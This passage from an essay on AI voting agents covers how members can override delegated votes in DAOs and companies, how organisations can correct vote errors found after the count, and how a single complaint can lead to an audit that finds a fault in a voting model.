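The members' silence reduced the chance that a vote was wrong only from 15% to 14.1%. If members caught 86% of wrong votes, as the best-prompted group did, their silence would reduce it to about 2.5%. Silence is therefore good evidence of consent only when members who disagree usually say so.

Nobody has measured how often principals catch a voting agent's errors. A principal can check a preview of one motion faster than a voter at a machine can check 13 contests, but the voter made her choices minutes earlier, while the principal may never have thought about the motion. An auditor could measure how often principals catch errors by using the Ann Arbor method. After getting members' consent, the auditor would send a few hundred of them deliberately wrong previews, count the objections, and correct every preview before the agents vote.

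### Override rules in DAOs and companies

Several blockchains let a principal's vote replace her delegate's. The delegates are often *validators*, the operators of the computers that process transactions. Token holders lend ("stake") their tokens to them. On Solana, a validator votes with all the tokens lent to it, except those whose holders vote themselves. Solana's *For Stakers* gives the example of a validator with 1,000 tokens, 800 of them from one holder. If she overrides the validator, only the other 200 count toward its vote. She can do this before or after the validator votes, according to Solana's *Cast Vote Override*.

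According to Cosmos' *Concepts*, a holder inherits her validator's vote unless she votes herself. Oasis originally let only validators vote, and its *ADR 0020* (2022) records the decision to add overrides. OpenZeppelin, which publishes widely used governance code for DAOs, offers an optional module that allows overrides while voting is open. Without it, a DAO's members may have no way to replace a delegate's vote.

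Withdrawing a delegation after the delegate has voted usually affects only later votes, because many DAOs fix everyone's voting power at a snapshot, often when voting starts. The forum answer *Do we need to delegate votes before a proposal is active?* explains that without a snapshot, Alice could vote with ten tokens and then send them to Bob, who could vote with them again. Some delegates offer their own remedy. When Saxemberg, a delegate on Polkadot, announced its vote on the Clarys.AI *Resubmission*, it linked to a "vote overrule" poll, which suggests that its supporters could reverse the vote together.

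Principals also have little chance to override a vote that the delegate casts in the last five minutes. Organisations could require voting agents to vote at least three days before the close and reserve the remaining time for principals to review and override those votes.

Many DAOs also use a *timelock*, a delay between the end of voting and when the software carries out the decision. The delay gives people time to notice a mistake, but the votes are already final, so it helps only if somebody has the power to cancel the decision. That power needs limits, or whoever holds it could veto any decision they disliked.

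Shareholders with a standing instruction can override it for one meeting without leaving the programme. A DAO vote may last only days, while shareholders usually have weeks to read the proxy materials. However, the yearly reminder of their instruction may not arrive around the time of a contested vote.

A corporate override can also get lost. In 2013 the asset manager T. Rowe Price meant to vote against the buyout of the computer maker Dell. Its voting system supported board-backed mergers by default, so staff had entered an instruction to vote against this one. After Dell postponed the meeting, a new record replaced the one containing the instruction, and the system voted the shares in favour by default. A court later ruled that the funds involved had lost their right to seek a higher price because of the vote, and T. Rowe paid its clients about $194 million. A voting agent should carry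 an override forward whenever the organisation reschedules a vote, and ask the principal again if the proposal itself has changed.

### Errors found after the count

If someone finds an error after voting has closed, the organisation can correct the count, hold a new vote or let the result stand. The right choice depends on whether the error could have changed the result and whether records from before the count show what the ballots should have been.

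Correction works when the records show how the agents decided to vote. Suppose the log shows that 450 agents decided to vote no on the fee, but the program that submits ballots sent yes. Correcting those votes changes the result from 5,400 to 4,600 in favor to 5,050 to 4,950 against. Nobody has to ask the 450 members what they want now, because the operator committed to their agents' decisions before anyone knew the result.

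If 1,500 agents misread the motion instead, the log contains the wrong decisions too, so the organisation would have to ask those members. A new vote for everyone is fairer than letting only those members vote again. The other ballots stand at 3,900 for and 4,600 against, so the motion would pass only if at least 1,101 of the 1,500 supported it. Both sides would know whose votes to pursue, and those members would vote knowing how the other ballots stood, which nobody else had known. In the new vote, members should cast their own ballots, or the operator should first show that it has fixed the fault, because the same agents could misread the motion again.

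The result can stand if the fault is too small to change it. A fault that affected 150 ballots could reduce the 800-vote margin by at most 300. The organisation should still tell those 150 members and correct their records. It should also look for related faults before relying on the figure of 150, since other affected ballots may have gone unnoticed.

Some decisions are hard to undo even when the vote was wrong. If the fee rises from $100 to $120, the organisation collects an extra $200,000 from its 10,000 members. It could keep that money in a separate account until the deadline for complaints has passed, as a timelock holds back a DAO's payments. If the money has already gone to an outsider who acted in good faith, the organisation may have to let the decision stand and compensate members. T. Rowe Price could compensate its clients because their loss could be calculated in money. A vote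 to expel a member needs a longer delay before it takes effect, because the harm from a wrongful expulsion can't be calculated that way.

### One complaint, many members

Waiting for a large number of complaints would let serious faults through. Bernhard and colleagues model an attacker who alters just enough ballots to change a result. If *m* is the margin as a share of all votes and *d* is the share of altered ballots that voters catch and correct, the share of voters who complain is

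*a* = *m* × *d* / (2 × (1 − *d*))

For the fee vote, with an 8% margin and 6.6% of errors caught, *a* is about 0.28%, so an error large enough to reverse the result would produce only about 28 complaints from 10,000 members. A rule that started an investigation only after 1% of members complained would miss it.

Low thresholds also produce false alarms, and the losing side might file complaints just to delay the result. A single complaint should therefore first trigger a quick search of the log, and only a confirmed fault that could have changed the result should lead to a new vote. Operators can use the log to check whether a complaint is plausible, whereas election officials usually have only the voter's word for what she chose.

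Suppose a member complains that her agent described the repeal of a fee limit as a fee cut. The operator looks up the model version and the line of her mandate that the agent relied on, then finds 1,500 other members with the same version and similar wording. An auditor interviews 30 of them at random. If agents voted wrongly for at least a tenth of the group, the interviews have about a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong vote.

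If the auditor confirms the fault, the operator should notify all 1,500 members, stop the model from voting on similar motions, and list earlier votes that the same misreading could have affected. Members shouldn't have to discover those votes one by one, as HABERMOLT's users do. The operator should also follow up complaints from people who blame themselves. In Ann Arbor, Bernhard and colleagues programmed a machine to alter every ballot, yet five of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy in the exit survey thought they might have caused it.

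The same model may vote for members of other organisations, who have no reason to suspect a fault until somebody tells them. Contracts should therefore require operators to report confirmed faults to the model's developer and to every organisation whose votes may be affected.
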